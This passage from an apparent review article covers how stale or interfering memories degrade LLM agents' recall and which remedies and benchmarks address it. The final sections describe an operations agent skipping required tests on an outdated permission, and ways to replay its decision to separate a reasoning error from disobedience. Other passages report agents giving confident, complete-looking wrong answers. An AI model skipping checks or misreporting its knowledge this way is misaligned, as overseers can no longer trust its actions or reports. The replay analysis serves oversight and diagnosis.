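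A follow-up prompt to "list every item by name" reversed all of the drop in the smaller model and 98% of it in the larger one. When the same text came before the elaboration, it recovered only half as much in the smaller model and made the larger one slightly worse.

The paper's abstract mentions no items from an unrelated category, which is the baseline that defines the effect in humans. Without that baseline, the drop in recall could be a general effect of putting more text between the items and the question. If talking at length about oranges lowers recall of storms, an unrelated category, as much as recall of bananas, the result isn't retrieval-induced forgetting.

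The drop may reflect how the model interprets the question rather than forgetting. A person can't look back at the study list, but Guo and colleagues point out that everything in a context window remains visible to the model. After a long passage about one item, a model might reasonably take a loosely worded question to be mainly about that item and leave out the rest. The success of the follow-up prompt fits this explanation. If the model wrote the list itself, it had access to the items all along, though if the prompt supplied the names, the recovery shows little except that the model could repeat them.

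Li and Wang argue that the original mentions are suppressed. After the follow-up prompt, the model's late layers attended to the original mentions only 0.42 times as much as before, so the prompt seems to work by creating a fresh copy for the model to read. But a fresh copy could reduce attention to the original whether or not the original was suppressed. A more informative result is that blocking the model's access to the elaboration made recall somewhat worse instead of restoring it, so the elaboration probably wasn't just drawing attention away when the model answered.

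A more specific question would help to show whether a model has forgotten an item or just left it out of its answer. If the model left out banana but can still retrieve it, it should answer correctly when asked "Which fruit on the list begins with b?" Psychologists use first letters as cues in much the same way.

Other work also gives reason not to assume that language models share human forgetting effects. People remember an object less well after denying a false description of it than after confirming a true one. Capuano, Boschert and Kaup (2025), in *Negation-Induced Forgetting in LLMs*, found this effect in ChatGPT-3.5, only marginal signs of it in GPT-4o mini, and none in Llama 3 70B. Li and Wang tested two models, both from the Qwen2.5 family, so others may behave differently.

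*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia) reports that when a model lists facts learned in training, such as the cities of a country, it first activates all the answers and then suppresses the ones it has already given. This is nearly the opposite of output interference in people, which makes the items still to come harder to recall.

### When use raises a record's rank

Designers were already ranking files by use before language model agents existed. Tempel, Niederée and colleagues (2019), in *Temporarily Unavailable*, compare human inhibition with desktop software that gives each document a "memory buoyancy", which falls as time passes since its last use. They propose combining it with relevance when the software ranks search results:

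score = α × relevance − β × inhibition, where α + β = 1

Suppose inhibition is 1 minus buoyancy, α is 0.7 and β is 0.3. The agent needs the backup schedule, which has a relevance of 0.8 but a buoyancy of 0.1 because nobody has opened it for weeks. The schedule scores 0.56 − 0.27 = 0.29. The host note has a relevance of 0.6 and a buoyancy of 0.9, so it scores 0.42 − 0.03 = 0.39 and ranks higher. Tempel and colleagues recognise this danger, since people often search for a document because they haven't used it lately and have forgotten where it is.

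The software they describe also does the reverse of retrieval-induced forgetting. When someone opens a document, the buoyancy of related documents rises too. In an agent with this feature, looking up db-5 would make its backup schedule easier to find.

Some agents' memory systems already take past use into account. *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents* (Hu, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives two early examples. MemoryBank updates a memory's strength when the agent recalls it, and Generative Agents tracks how recently the agent accessed each memory. *The Retriever Should Remember* (2026) proposes storing which memories have helped with which kinds of question. That should limit the problem, since a note's usefulness for questions about hosts needn't count for much in a question about backups.

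MEMOIR, a system by Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, raises a record's importance when the agent's answer shares words with it. Leaving out some other terms, its score is:

score = similarity × (1 + importance) + exploration bonus

Importance runs from 0 to 1 and never falls, so heavy use can double the part of the score that comes from similarity. Anand and colleagues see that this creates a loop, because records that the search already returns get more chances to earn importance. They call the result "lock-in". The exploration bonus is meant to counter it by favouring records that the search has rarely returned:

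bonus = 0.05 × √(ln(1 + *t*) / (1 + *n*))

Here *t* is the number of queries so far and *n* is how often the search has returned the record. After 200 queries, the bonus is about 0.12 for a record never returned and 0.02 for one returned 50 times. Suppose the backup schedule has a similarity of 0.8 and no importance, while the host note has a similarity of 0.5 and full importance. The backup schedule scores 0.92 and the host note 1.02, so the less relevant note still ranks higher. With these settings, the bonus can reorder records whose scores are close, but it can't undo strong lock-in.

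Anand and colleagues tested MEMOIR on 1,905 questions about ten long conversations. Without importance scores, the top five results contained 58.8% of the evidence needed. Adding the scores without the bonus raised that share by 0.42 points, which could be chance. With the bonus, the gain was 1.13 points, or 1.50 when only confident answers could raise a record's importance. Lock-in would produce a larger gain with the bonus, but they didn't test whether the difference between 0.42 and 1.13 was reliable, or measure whether the records that fell in rank were related to the heavily used ones.

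A simulation in *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) shows how concentrated memory use can become. In one kind of network, the most-used memory was used about five times as often as the median one with retrieval turned off, and 38 times as often when retrieval favoured frequently used memories. This concentration doesn't amount to forgetting, because the agent may still retrieve a rarely used memory when it needs it.

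### Changing only the history of use

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Hu and colleagues, whose system works in the opposite direction. In its simplest version, each record loses part of its score every time the search returns it:

new score = score × (1 − 0.5 × *n* / (*n* + 3))

A record that the search has returned three times loses a quarter of its score, and no record can lose more than half. To isolate the effect of past use, the researchers held the stored conversations, the 1,527 questions and the original keyword scores fixed. They set *n* by hand for chosen records and measured how much of the evidence reached the top ten results. With no history of use, 51.9% of the evidence reached the top ten.

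| Earlier retrievals | Change when competing records have them | Change when the right records have them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2.9 points | −10.5 points |
| 8 | +5.0 points | −21.7 points |
| 32 | +5.4 points | −29.9 points |

Across these conditions, success ranges from 22% to 57%, although the store's contents stay the same. This is good evidence that past use can make a record harder to retrieve if the software factors it into the ranking. But the researchers used the answer key to choose which records to demote. When use counts built up naturally, demoting used records raised the score by only 1.5 points. Promoting used records instead removed that gain.

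One of their experiments closely matches the inhibition account. They demoted the wrong records that competed on one question, then asked the next question. Scores on the first question rose by 2.0 to 5.3 points, while scores on the next fell by 0.2 to 1.0. People seem to make a similar trade when they suppress "banana" to recall "orange", but their later recall suffers much more.

A more selective version of the system demotes only the returned records that a small language model judges irrelevant. It improved the agents' final answers by 0.7 to 3.4 points in all 15 combinations of memory system and benchmark. Software that suppresses competing records can therefore be useful on average, and Tempel and colleagues make a similar argument about inhibition in people.

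### Whether it could weaken old values

Forgetting a related memory would be useful if that memory were out of date. According to the inhibition account, each time a person recalls a friend's new telephone number, the old number competes with it and becomes weaker. An agent that ranks records higher the more they are used might similarly push db-5 further above db-1 to db-4 with every lookup.

On the day of a move, ranking by use, like ACT-R's base level, favours the old, heavily used db-4 note. In MEMOIR, if the agent answers "db-4", the words that answer shares with the old note can raise the note's importance further. Requiring a confident answer may not help much, since Chattaraj and Raj found that models rarely showed doubt when they gave old values. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that confident mistakes can reinforce the wrong records. They have built an optional step that retires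 the older of two conflicting notes and passes on at most half of its importance, but they haven't yet evaluated it at scale.

Demoting records by use has the opposite problem. After 60 lookups, the db-4 note would have lost nearly half its score, which would help a new db-5 note overtake it. But after two months of daily use, the db-5 note would have lost just as much, because the demotion depends on the number of past uses, which is a poor indicator of which value is current.

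### An experiment that would settle it

No published test of agents seems to compare practised, related and unrelated records. The 1994 design would be easy to adapt. The store could hold six facts about each of eight services, such as its host, backup schedule, owner and log folder. The services would be invented so that the agent couldn't know the answers from training. In the practice phase, the agent would do tasks that repeatedly needed three of the facts about four of the services. Then, in a new session, it would do tasks that needed each of the 48 facts once. The researchers would vary which facts the agent practised so that the easy facts didn't all end up in one group.

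The measure would be the success rate on unrelated facts minus the rate on related, unpractised ones. To detect a gap as large as 68% versus 55%, the researchers would need roughly 220 answers about each kind of fact, or about 18 runs. They should also record whether the search returned each fact and whether the agent then used it, because a failure at either point would lower the success rate.

The same tasks should run with several kinds of memory:

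- a fixed store, where earlier lookups can't affect the search
- a store that raises records by use, with and without an exploration bonus
- a store that demotes irrelevant records
- a fixed store tested in the same session as the practice, so that the earlier work is still in the context window

With the fixed store and a new session, any gap beyond chance would point to a flaw in the experiment. If a gap appeared only when use raised a record's rank, the loop would be the cause. If it appeared in the same session with a fixed store, Li and Wang's effect would be the likelier cause, and questions that named the missing fact could show whether the model couldn't recall it or just hadn't mentioned it. A final round could change each service's host after practice and count how often the agent still used the old host, since a ranking rule that passed the first test might fail this one.

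## Ways to reduce interference and what they cost

Most remedies look for outdated records directly instead of judging them by past use. Developers can apply them when the agent writes a memory, while the memory is stored, when a search runs, or when the model reads the results. They can also train a model to handle changes better. A remedy applied early only has to run once, but it runs before anyone knows what later tasks will need. A remedy applied during search or reading can use the current question, but it has to run again each time.

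### Deciding what still holds when news arrives

Write-time invalidation means marking or removing outdated records when new information arrives, before any question is asked. CUPMEM, the prototype that did well on *STALE*, works this way. It files each memory in a slot, such as the user's home city, and extracts possible changes from every new conversation. It then collects old memories that a change might affect from the changed slot, related slots, and a search of the whole store. Related slots matter because a broken leg, for example, may mean that a stored cycling routine is out of date.

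A language model then decides whether to keep each collected memory, mark it stale, replace it with a new value, or mark its slot unknown, which means the old value is unsafe to use and the new one has not been established. When a question comes, the answering model gets active memories as facts and stale ones as history, and it is not allowed to rely on the old value of an unknown slot.

Suppose the operations agent worked like this when engineers moved the database from db-4 to db-5:

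| Record | Before the move | Decision | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database is on db-4 | Active | Replace | Stale, with a link to the db-5 record |
| The move off db-4 is planned for Thursday | Active | Stale | History only |
| Back up at 02:00, when db-4's disks are quiet | Active | Unknown | No current time until the agent checks |
| The week-five outage happened on db-2 | Active | Keep | Active |
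| The database is on db-5 | Not yet written | New | Active |

A deployment now gets db-5, and someone who asks about the outage still gets db-2. The backup note is harder to handle. A search can find it here because it mentions db-4, but if the agent had shortened it to "back up at 02:00", the wording would not show that the time depended on the old host. A link from the note to the host record would solve this, and programmers have long used such links in databases.

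None of this affects the permission to skip tests. To limit that permission, the agent would have to write down its scope at the start ("this fix only") or give it an expiry date.

With GPT-4o mini as the model, CUPMEM raised the overall score on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%:

| Question | Same thing, model alone | Same thing, CUPMEM | Knock-on, model alone | Knock-on, CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 30% | 91% | 9.5% | 89% |
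| False premise | 0% | 78% | 0% | 75% |
| Practical request | 11% | 32% | 1.5% | 43% |

CUPMEM is much better at recognising a change than at acting on one. Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system did better than CUPMEM on practical requests, so the choice of model probably matters more than the memory system for those requests. CUPMEM's large gain on false premises comes partly from its design, which explicitly blocks premises that conflict with its records. Its slots cover everyday personal life, so an operations agent would need a different set.

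On *MEME*, a benchmark of memories that depend on one another, six memory systems averaged 3% on questions where a change to one fact affects another. Only an agent that kept its memory in files and ran on Claude Opus 4.7 partly closed the gap, at about 70 times the baseline cost.

CUPMEM's explicit decision to retire a memory resembles the removal step that Ecker and colleagues describe in people. Its design draws on statistical models that infer a hidden state from scattered evidence. Ordinary database versioning would supply the status marks and links, but it would not infer, for example, that a broken leg affects a commute.

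### What a wrong decision costs

*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* measures how labelling errors affect a filter for out-of-date memories. Each question came with about ten short memories, and the filter dropped those labelled out of date before the model read the rest. With perfect labels, the filter raised the accuracy of three models by 18.6 to 23.0 percentage points. With half the labels changed at random, it lowered accuracy by 17.6 to 18.1 points.

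A filter does more harm by dropping facts it should have kept than by keeping facts it should have dropped. A model can sometimes work out which of two hosts is current, but it can't recover a host that the filter removed. At the lower of two error rates, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 18.0 points when the filter's only mistakes were keeping facts it should have dropped, but 4.7 points when its only mistakes were dropping facts it should have kept. At twice that error rate, wrongly keeping facts left a gain of 10.7 points, while wrongly dropping them led to a loss of 3.3 points, though that loss could be chance.

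Keeping every memory and adding labels can also lower accuracy. When about 61% of the labels were right, GPT-4o mini scored 11.8 points lower with labelled memories than with the same memories unlabelled. Wrong labels led it to wrong answers even though the right fact was always among the memories.

Overall label accuracy is also a poor predictor of whether filtering will improve answers. A simple rule-based labeller got 81% of labels right, but filtering by those labels didn't improve GPT-4o mini's answers. One reason is that the labeller treated a repeated statement as a duplicate. If engineers moved the database from db-4 to db-5 and then back again, it would discard the second "db-4" and label db-5 as current.

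Another failure came from grouping facts too broadly. On multi-hop questions from FactConsolidation, GPT-4o mini often put facts about different things in one group, and the filter then deleted all but the newest. Accuracy fell from 9% to 4%. The operations agent would make the same mistake if it filed "the reporting database is on db-5" under "database host" and retired the booking service's record. After a new procedure split each question into steps, filtering raised accuracy from 14% to 28%. But the prompts had been adjusted on the same questions, and on 100 new ones the gain was three points, which could be due to chance.

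The paper recommends deleting memories only after a test on labelled examples from the same kind of work, and keeping everything if no labels are available. Its trial used 102 test questions to decide whether to filter at each error rate. This gave 65.5% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for always filtering and 56.9% for never filtering. The test improved little on always filtering on average, but it prevented the worst losses.

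Marking old records as outdated instead of deleting them makes mistakes reversible, and versioned databases do this by default. *ChronoMem* (2026) applies version control to agent memory so that a user can roll it back. It is hard to work out which version a request in ordinary language refers to. On one set of long conversations, a combined keyword and similarity search ranked the right version first only 12.0% of the time. Keeping every version is therefore of limited use without a good way to find the right one. ChronoMem did substantially better than the combined search by indexing whole versions.

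### Repairing a note or reading the source again

When a record changes, the agent can repair the notes that depended on it, rebuild all its notes, or keep no notes and go back to the source. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared these options using hospital records from intensive care. The agent had to list a patient's medications after a document was withdrawn as misfiled or replaced by a version with a different dose. Each note linked to the document it came from, so the repair method could recompute only the affected notes.

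Revising the notes by repair took a fifth to a tenth as many tokens as rebuilding them. But over the whole process, including writing the original notes, repair still used far more tokens than having no notes. After a withdrawal, Qwen2.5-7B used an average of 1,827 tokens when it reread the current documents, 7,375 with repair and 9,717 with rebuilding.

The records were very short, which favours rereading. When Chu lengthened them to about 10,000 tokens, notes became cheaper than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses, partly because the model stopped taking notes early. Rereading only the relevant documents was cheapest at every length.

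Rereading also picked up the new dose for all 13 patients in a development test, while repair and rebuilding did so for eight or nine. In every miss, the model left out the new dose, which was in its prompt, rather than giving the old one. It had usually left out the same line before the dose changed. When success also required keeping every other medication, there was no statistically reliable difference between rereading and the other two methods.

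The operations agent shouldn't rely on a remembered host if a configuration file gives the current one. A note of the file's location will go stale much less often than a note that the host is db-5. Memory is more useful for information that has no other source, such as an engineer's spoken instruction. Database designers routinely make a similar choice between storing a computed result and computing it again.

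### Cleaning up the store

Some systems tidy their memories periodically, without waiting for a particular update. Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, store conversations as a graph of people, places, events and other items, with links between them. At intervals, the software gives each item a score:

score = 0.35 × recency + 0.25 × frequency + 0.20 × connections + 0.20 × newness

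Recency halves every 90 days after an item's last use, and newness halves every 1,000 turns of conversation after its creation. The software deletes any item that scores below 0.10.

A test of this rule used LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. The rule removed 9.8% of the 27,021 items in a graph. Word overlap with the correct answers didn't change, while the share of answers that a language model judged correct fell from 30.0% to 28.4%, which could be chance. The test didn't compare the rule with deleting the same number of items at random, so it isn't clear how much the score contributed.

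The rule would not help the operations agent. An item last used *t* days ago scores at least 0.35 × 2^(−*t*/90) from recency alone, and this takes about 163 days to fall below 0.10. The agent is three months old, so the rule would delete none of its host records. In a longer deployment, the rule might delete a rarely used backup procedure while keeping an outdated host that the agent had looked up every day.

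The weights come from research on forgetting curves, which describe how human memory fades with time. Rusu and colleagues found that their graph sometimes kept an earlier value when a newer one arrived without a confidence score. An ordinary database might have handled this better, and they suggest keeping the last value written. Their graph also did worse than a plain similarity search over the original text. On questions about something the assistant had said earlier, the graph scored 61% and the plain search 91%, probably because breaking a message into items loses its exact content.

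A closer imitation of biology comes from Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*. During sleep, the brain is thought to weaken connections generally, replay important memories and let others fade. Xie's system, SleepGate, does something similar with the key and value vectors that a model keeps for the text it has read. It looks for entries that a later, similar entry may have superseded. A small network then gives each entry a retention score *r* between 0 and 1, and the system adds a bias to that entry's attention score:

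bias = 5 × ln *r*

This multiplies the entry's weight by *r*⁵ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. An entry with *r* = 0.01 practically disappears. Xie argues that the method can recover from mistakes because it weakens entries without deleting them. But a score of 0.5, which suggests the network is undecided, cuts the weight to 1/32 of its original value, so a current value would need a score close to 1 to keep most of its weight.

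SleepGate scored 99.5% at an interference depth of 5 and 97.0% at a depth of 10, while five alternatives stayed below 18%. The model had only 793,000 parameters, and much larger models handle this many updates without help, so the result is weak evidence about how SleepGate would affect them. The tested version also left out the step that merges related entries into summaries, which is the part most like consolidation. Without that step, SleepGate is close to the attention routing described earlier, except that a network learns which entries to suppress. Like routing, it needs access to the model's internals.

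### Showing only what the question needs

*What Should an Agent Forget?* describes RD-Forget, a system that leaves the archive unchanged and controls what goes into the model's context. When a question arrives, a language model reads the stored history, extracts the relevant facts, and assigns each one to a slot defined by a subject, a relation and a scope. If two facts share a slot, the newer suppresses the older, unless the question is about the past. The answering model receives at most 2,048 tokens of selected facts.

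Slots keep an update from replacing unrelated facts. If Mira leaves a job at Acme for one at Beryl, the new job replaces the old one, but the fact that Beryl is in Lyon stays because it has a different slot. The operations agent could similarly use the slot "booking service, database host, production", which the reporting database wouldn't share.

The researchers removed parts of the system in turn, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model:

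| Version | Conversations | Changed facts | FactConsolidation, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.9% | 93.6% | 74.0% |
| Replaced facts stay active | 68.6% | 60.3% | 51.0% |
| Notes written without seeing the question | 77.9% | 82.1% | 56.0% |
| Replaced facts can't return | 88.4% | 91.0% | 65.0% |

The second row may exaggerate the harm of old facts. The answering model sees each fact's status, so in that version it reads an outdated fact labeled "active", which is worse than reading one with no label. The third row is a fairer estimate of what a system loses by preparing its memory before it knows the question. If the system waits for the question instead, a model has to read the history again each time. The 2,048-token limit doesn't include that reading, which would take a lot of compute after months of server logs.

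The design comes from information theory, and many databases can already answer a query as of an earlier date. The design also fits the finding by Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle that a label given only after study can still help recall.

### Letting code pick the newest version

A narrower remedy acts between the search and the answer. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, divide the work in two. A language model lists every retrieved fact that matches the question, without choosing among them, and a line of code then returns the one with the highest version number. They tested this on single-hop questions from FactConsolidation with GPT-4o mini:

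| Method | Average of four list lengths | Longest list |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| The model lists the matches, then picks | 76.0% | 82% |
| The model lists the matches, then code picks | 78.0% | 82% |

Most of the gain comes from listing the candidates first. Using code instead of the model to make the final choice added two points on average and nothing on the longest list. The first method also generated text with a more random setting, so skipping the list doesn't explain all of its shortfall. Code is still worth using where it applies, because it takes little compute, gives the same result every time and leaves a record that an engineer can check.

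The rule works only when the newest value is the right answer. On 45 LongMemEval questions about changed facts, the agent got 26 right with the rule and 29 when it answered directly, a difference that could be chance. The questions it got wrong with the rule included one about a previous state and one that needed several values combined. The archive still holds the answers to such questions, but the agent needs a different rule for them.

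*MoM* (2026) compares similar retrieved messages in pairs and asks a model whether they give different values for the same thing. If they do, the software drops the one with the earlier date, so the model never has to judge which is older. *Memorix* (2026) lets an agent pin its memory to a particular version. Its tests include 212 programming tasks for specific versions of two software libraries, where the newest documentation can be the wrong one to use. An operations agent that maintains an old release alongside a current one would also need to pin its memory by version.

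Retrieving the latest row is standard database practice. Interference theory adds only a reason to keep the other rows away from the model.

### Reminders at the right moment

A model can also have the right information and stop acting on it. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Meta, 2026) adds a second model that watches the agent. At each step, this helper reads the last eight messages and updates its own notes on facts, failed attempts and open problems. It then either sends the agent a short reminder or sends nothing. In one customer-service case, a user claimed Gold status, but the airline's records showed an ordinary member. The helper reminded the agent to rely on the records before paying compensation.

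With Claude Opus 4.6 as the helper, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on 85 command-line tasks and from 55.0% to 61.8% on 278 customer-service tasks. When Opus 4.6 also did the work itself, the gains were about 2.5 points on each. A separate comparison on the customer-service tasks tested which parts of the design mattered:

| What Sonnet 4.5 receives | Average of three domains | Average of all tasks |
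|---|---|---|
| No help | 57.5% | 55.0% |
| Reminders when the helper thinks them useful | 64.3% | 61.2% |
| A reminder at every step | 63.5% | 61.5% |
| All the helper's notes at every step | 61.5% | 58.6% |
| Reminders from a helper that keeps no notes | 61.0% | 60.8% |

Selective and constant reminders are effectively tied, although the paper concludes that selective reminders are best. Selective reminders did better on one of the two averages and worse on the other by about one task. Choosing what a reminder says has a clearer benefit, since showing all the notes did worse than either kind of reminder.

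The last row casts more doubt on the idea that memory causes the gain. Across all tasks, a helper with no notes achieved 5.8 of the 6.2 points. Much of the benefit may come from having a stronger model monitor Sonnet's work.

Every step also requires a call to that stronger model, even when it gives no reminder. A cheaper helper may not work without training. Qwen3.5-27B slightly lowered another agent's average reward, from 0.709 to 0.693, and raised it to 0.734 only after training. Reminders delete nothing from the agent's history, but the helper can delete its own notes, and a confident reminder based on an outdated note could do harm. The best time to remind the operations agent is just before it runs a command that changes something, when "the permission to skip tests covered one urgent fix" could still prevent a mistake.

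### Forgetting within a conversation

If old and new values are both in the context window, the model itself has to disregard the old ones. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, call this in-context forgetting, meaning that a model ignores interfering information while still using the rest, with no change to its weights. On their benchmark, ICF-Bench, which has about 2,000 multi-turn dialogues, models did well without interfering information but struggled when it was present. Models that remembered better without interference weren't reliably better at forgetting when it was present, so a developer can't choose a model for this job by its score on an ordinary recall test. The effect of longer conversations varied by type of scenario.

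The idea resembles directed forgetting in people. Wang and Sun's instruction to forget barely helped, however, and their mock exchange also made models ignore useful material. Instructions that name the likely confusion, such as contrast edges, have worked better.

Having agents reason before they act on a memory may be more effective. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave agents a correct note and then, in some runs, announced a change that made it wrong. It measured how far the agents' actions followed the announcement, with zero meaning no net response. Agents that acted immediately scored 0.07 with Qwen3-8B and 0.11 with Qwen3.5-9B. When they reasoned first, the scores rose to 0.33 and 0.31. Labels added another 0.13 for Qwen3-8B when it reasoned, but had no clear effect on agents that acted immediately. Even the higher scores are modest, but reasoning removes nothing from memory and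 takes only extra time and tokens.

### Limited notes and training

Compaction forces an agent to discard text whether or not it knows which memories are out of date. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* tested this with perfect labels for outdated memories and a limit on the number of words the model could read. GPT-4o mini scored 59.8% when it saw every memory, including outdated ones. It scored 80.4% with a limit of 90 words, which was enough for nearly everything still valid. It scored 74.5% at 60 words but only 48.0% at 40, because the current fact was missing for many questions. A fairly small cut can therefore take a summary from better than the full history to worse.

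Agents that write their own summaries have no perfect labels. On LongMemEval's questions about changed facts, GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly with the full history and 77% when it had to rely on a limited memory that it maintained itself. In another test, accuracy fell from 68% to 28% as the conversation grew 24 times longer. Enlarging the memory in proportion did not detectably improve accuracy, though that comparison had only 25 questions. If the result holds up, the problem is more the agent's failure to update what it has written than a lack of space.

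Training can reduce the loss at least a little. In the same experiments, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, was trained with rewards for answering with current values and penalties for answering with old ones. Its accuracy on unseen conversations rose from 9.0% to 16.7% in a single training run. LongMemEval has 78 questions of this kind, so the figures would correspond to 7 and 13 correct answers.

Neither psychology nor database practice suggests this kind of reward, although a database would avoid the original problem by keeping every version. The reward could also teach a model to track only current values and not save old ones. After the next compaction, the model may then be unable to identify which host failed in week five. Until training works much better than this, it is safer to keep the full history outside the context window and treat the agent's summary as a guide to it.

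## What stale memory means for reliability and oversight

A team can use these remedies only if it notices that its agent's memory is failing, which is hard because an old value usually looks just like a current one. Chattaraj and Raj report that more than 97% of the wrong answers in their interference test carried no sign of uncertainty. They also used a language model to check the cases where the tested model gave no value. It found explicit refusals in 8.6% of those cases for questions about the latest value, and in none for questions about the first.

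The 97% seems to cover both questions. For latest values alone, the reported counts imply about 96%. The figure also includes values that a model left out. An engineer who had asked for a single host would notice a missing value but would have no such warning of an old one, because nothing about the name db-3 suggests that it is out of date.

### Reliability over fifty sessions

An agent's reliability also depends on its history, so testing a new agent can miss errors that appear only later. Zhu and colleagues built AgingBench to measure how reliability declines as the history grows, and to trace errors to how the agent writes, retrieves or uses its memories. Their synthetic histories cover six kinds of assistant, from a researcher's helper to a software planner. In the main test, each history has 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens. The user states a set of facts in the first eight sessions,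 and the agent answers the same questions about them at ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50. Meanwhile, similar facts about other people accumulate, and some of the user's own details go through 24 versions.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of degradation, each with its own measure:

- Compression: the agent drops or blurs details as it writes and rewrites its notes. The measure is the share of facts missing from memory at session 50.
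- Interference: a fact is still in memory, but similar records crowd it out. The measure is the fall in accuracy on facts that memory still holds.
- Revision: a value changes and the agent gives an old version. The measure is the share of changed values for which this happens at session 50.
- Maintenance: someone changes the agent itself, for example by replacing the model that looks after its memory. The measure is how many more facts disappear than in a matching run without the change.

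What they call interference is closest to cue overload, because none of the facts involved has changed. Revision is closer to proactive interference.

The next table gives accuracy on unchanged facts at sessions 8 and 50. The notebook is a set of notes that the model edits after every session. The rolling summary keeps the latest session word for word and compresses everything older to about 2% of its length.

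| Memory | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 93% → 8% | 100% → 94% | 97% → 97% |
| Similarity search | 95% → 58% | 99% → 62% | 98% → 69% |
| Notebook | 48% → 19% | 90% → 87% | 97% → 92% |
| Rolling summary | 52% → 7% | 49% → 2% | 91% → 8% |

With Claude Haiku 5.5, all four kinds of memory scored above 90% at session 8, so an early test would have shown little difference between them. By session 50, their scores ranged from 8% to 97%.

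The losses also took different forms. These are the results with GPT-6 Luna, including three published systems in which a model turns conversations into small memories:

| Memory | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 0% | 37% | 54% | 0% |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22% | 85% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 18% | 35% | 1% |
| SimpleMem | 0% | 11% | 9% | 0% |
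| Notebook | 9% | 3% | 6% | 18% |
| Rolling summary | 97% | 17% | 4% | −1% |

Similarity search lost no facts but often returned old values, while the rolling summary kept up with changes but lost nearly everything else. Zhu and colleagues rightly conclude that no memory system is best on every measure, though the notebook came close with Claude Haiku 5.5, with losses of 1%, 3%, 4% and 0%. With GPT-4o mini, the notebook lost 76% of the facts. A capable model that edits its own notes may therefore be a good choice for the operations agent, as long as a weaker model does not later take over the notes.

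Upgrading to a newer model can also damage an agent's memory. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a rolling summary that Haiku 4.5 had maintained for 30 sessions, the share of facts lost was 64 percentage points higher than when Haiku 4.5 continued. A team that tested the new model on a fresh agent would have seen 91% accuracy and probably approved the upgrade.

In longer histories of 200 sessions, an agent using GPT-6 Luna and similarity search gave the current version of a changed value 96% of the time after ten versions, 53% after 20 and 32% after 30. Each search returned ten results, so if every version matched the question equally well, the newest would be among them 50% of the time with 20 versions and 33% with 30. The agent's results are close to these figures, which is roughly what cue overload predicts, but the closeness is partly luck because the agent could search up to five times.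 With the full history in its context window, the agent still gave the current value 83% of the time after 30 versions, though it could say how many versions there had been only 6% of the time.

As competing facts accumulated, the agent with similarity search rarely admitted that it didn't know and more often gave somebody else's value. The prompt asked for only a name or a number, which discourages a model from expressing doubt, so this result may understate how often the agent would otherwise admit uncertainty. But Zhu and colleagues also tried requests such as drafting an email to "my current nutritionist". Accuracy fell further, and the agent asked the user for the missing detail in only a minority of the failed replies. Most of the failed replies were complete-looking drafts that left the name out, used a placeholder or named the wrong person.

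An agent that correctly says it doesn't know something may later give a wrong answer. In one run, GPT-4o mini deleted 86 notes from its notebook in a single update and kept five. When asked soon afterwards for the user's favourite cosmetics brand, it correctly replied that it had no such information. By session 40, it was naming a brand that the user's college roommate liked, because new notes contained a plausible wrong answer.

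### Replaying a decision with a different memory

Suppose the operations agent deploys this morning's routine update without running the tests. An engineer reading the log would see only the command. The agent may have relied on the permission from week five, misjudged whether that permission applied, or ignored a rule it understood.

AgingBench can show which part of a memory system failed. In one of its cases, six of seven systems answered that a user's budgeting app worked with StarlingBank, when it was another person's app that did. A perfect retriever corrected three of the six. The other three had lost the right answer when they wrote their memories. For the skipped tests, an engineer could compare the original message with the stored note. If the message allowed skipping tests only for one urgent fix and the note reads "skipping tests is fine", the agent lost the limit when it wrote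 the note.

That comparison doesn't establish that the note caused this morning's decision. To find out, an investigator can restore the agent to the moment before the deployment, in a copy of its environment, and replay the step with one record changed:

- the original note
- no note about skipping tests
- an unrelated note of the same length, for example about where the logs are
- an updated note: "Permission to skip tests covered one urgent fix in week five and has expired"

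Everything else should stay the same, including any standing rule to run the tests. The unrelated note checks whether the agent reacts to the content of the permission or just to having one more record in view. Different causes should produce different patterns:

| Replay | Stale permission | Expiry read but not applied | Cause outside the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original note | Skips tests | Skips tests | Skips tests |
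| No note | Runs tests | Runs tests | Skips tests |
| Unrelated note | Runs tests | Runs tests | Skips tests |
| Updated note | Runs tests | Skips tests | Skips tests |

If the agent skips the tests despite the updated note, the investigator can ask a copy of it whether the permission covers this deployment. A wrong answer points to a reasoning error. If the copy answers correctly and then skips the tests, that looks more like disobedience but doesn't prove it, since *STALE* found that models often recognise a change without acting on it.

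The last column covers both disobedience and innocent causes. For example, the agent might have written a deployment script with the tests turned off in week five and used it ever since. Removing the note would leave the script in place, so the investigator also has to look for records the agent created because of the permission.

A single replay is weak evidence of what caused an action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that replays may not reproduce an action, because models behave somewhat randomly and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. For example, the agent might skip the tests in 12 of 20 replays with the original note and in 2 of 20 with the unrelated one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 450 such comparisons. The two skips with the unrelated note would suggest that the original note was the main cause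 but not the only one.

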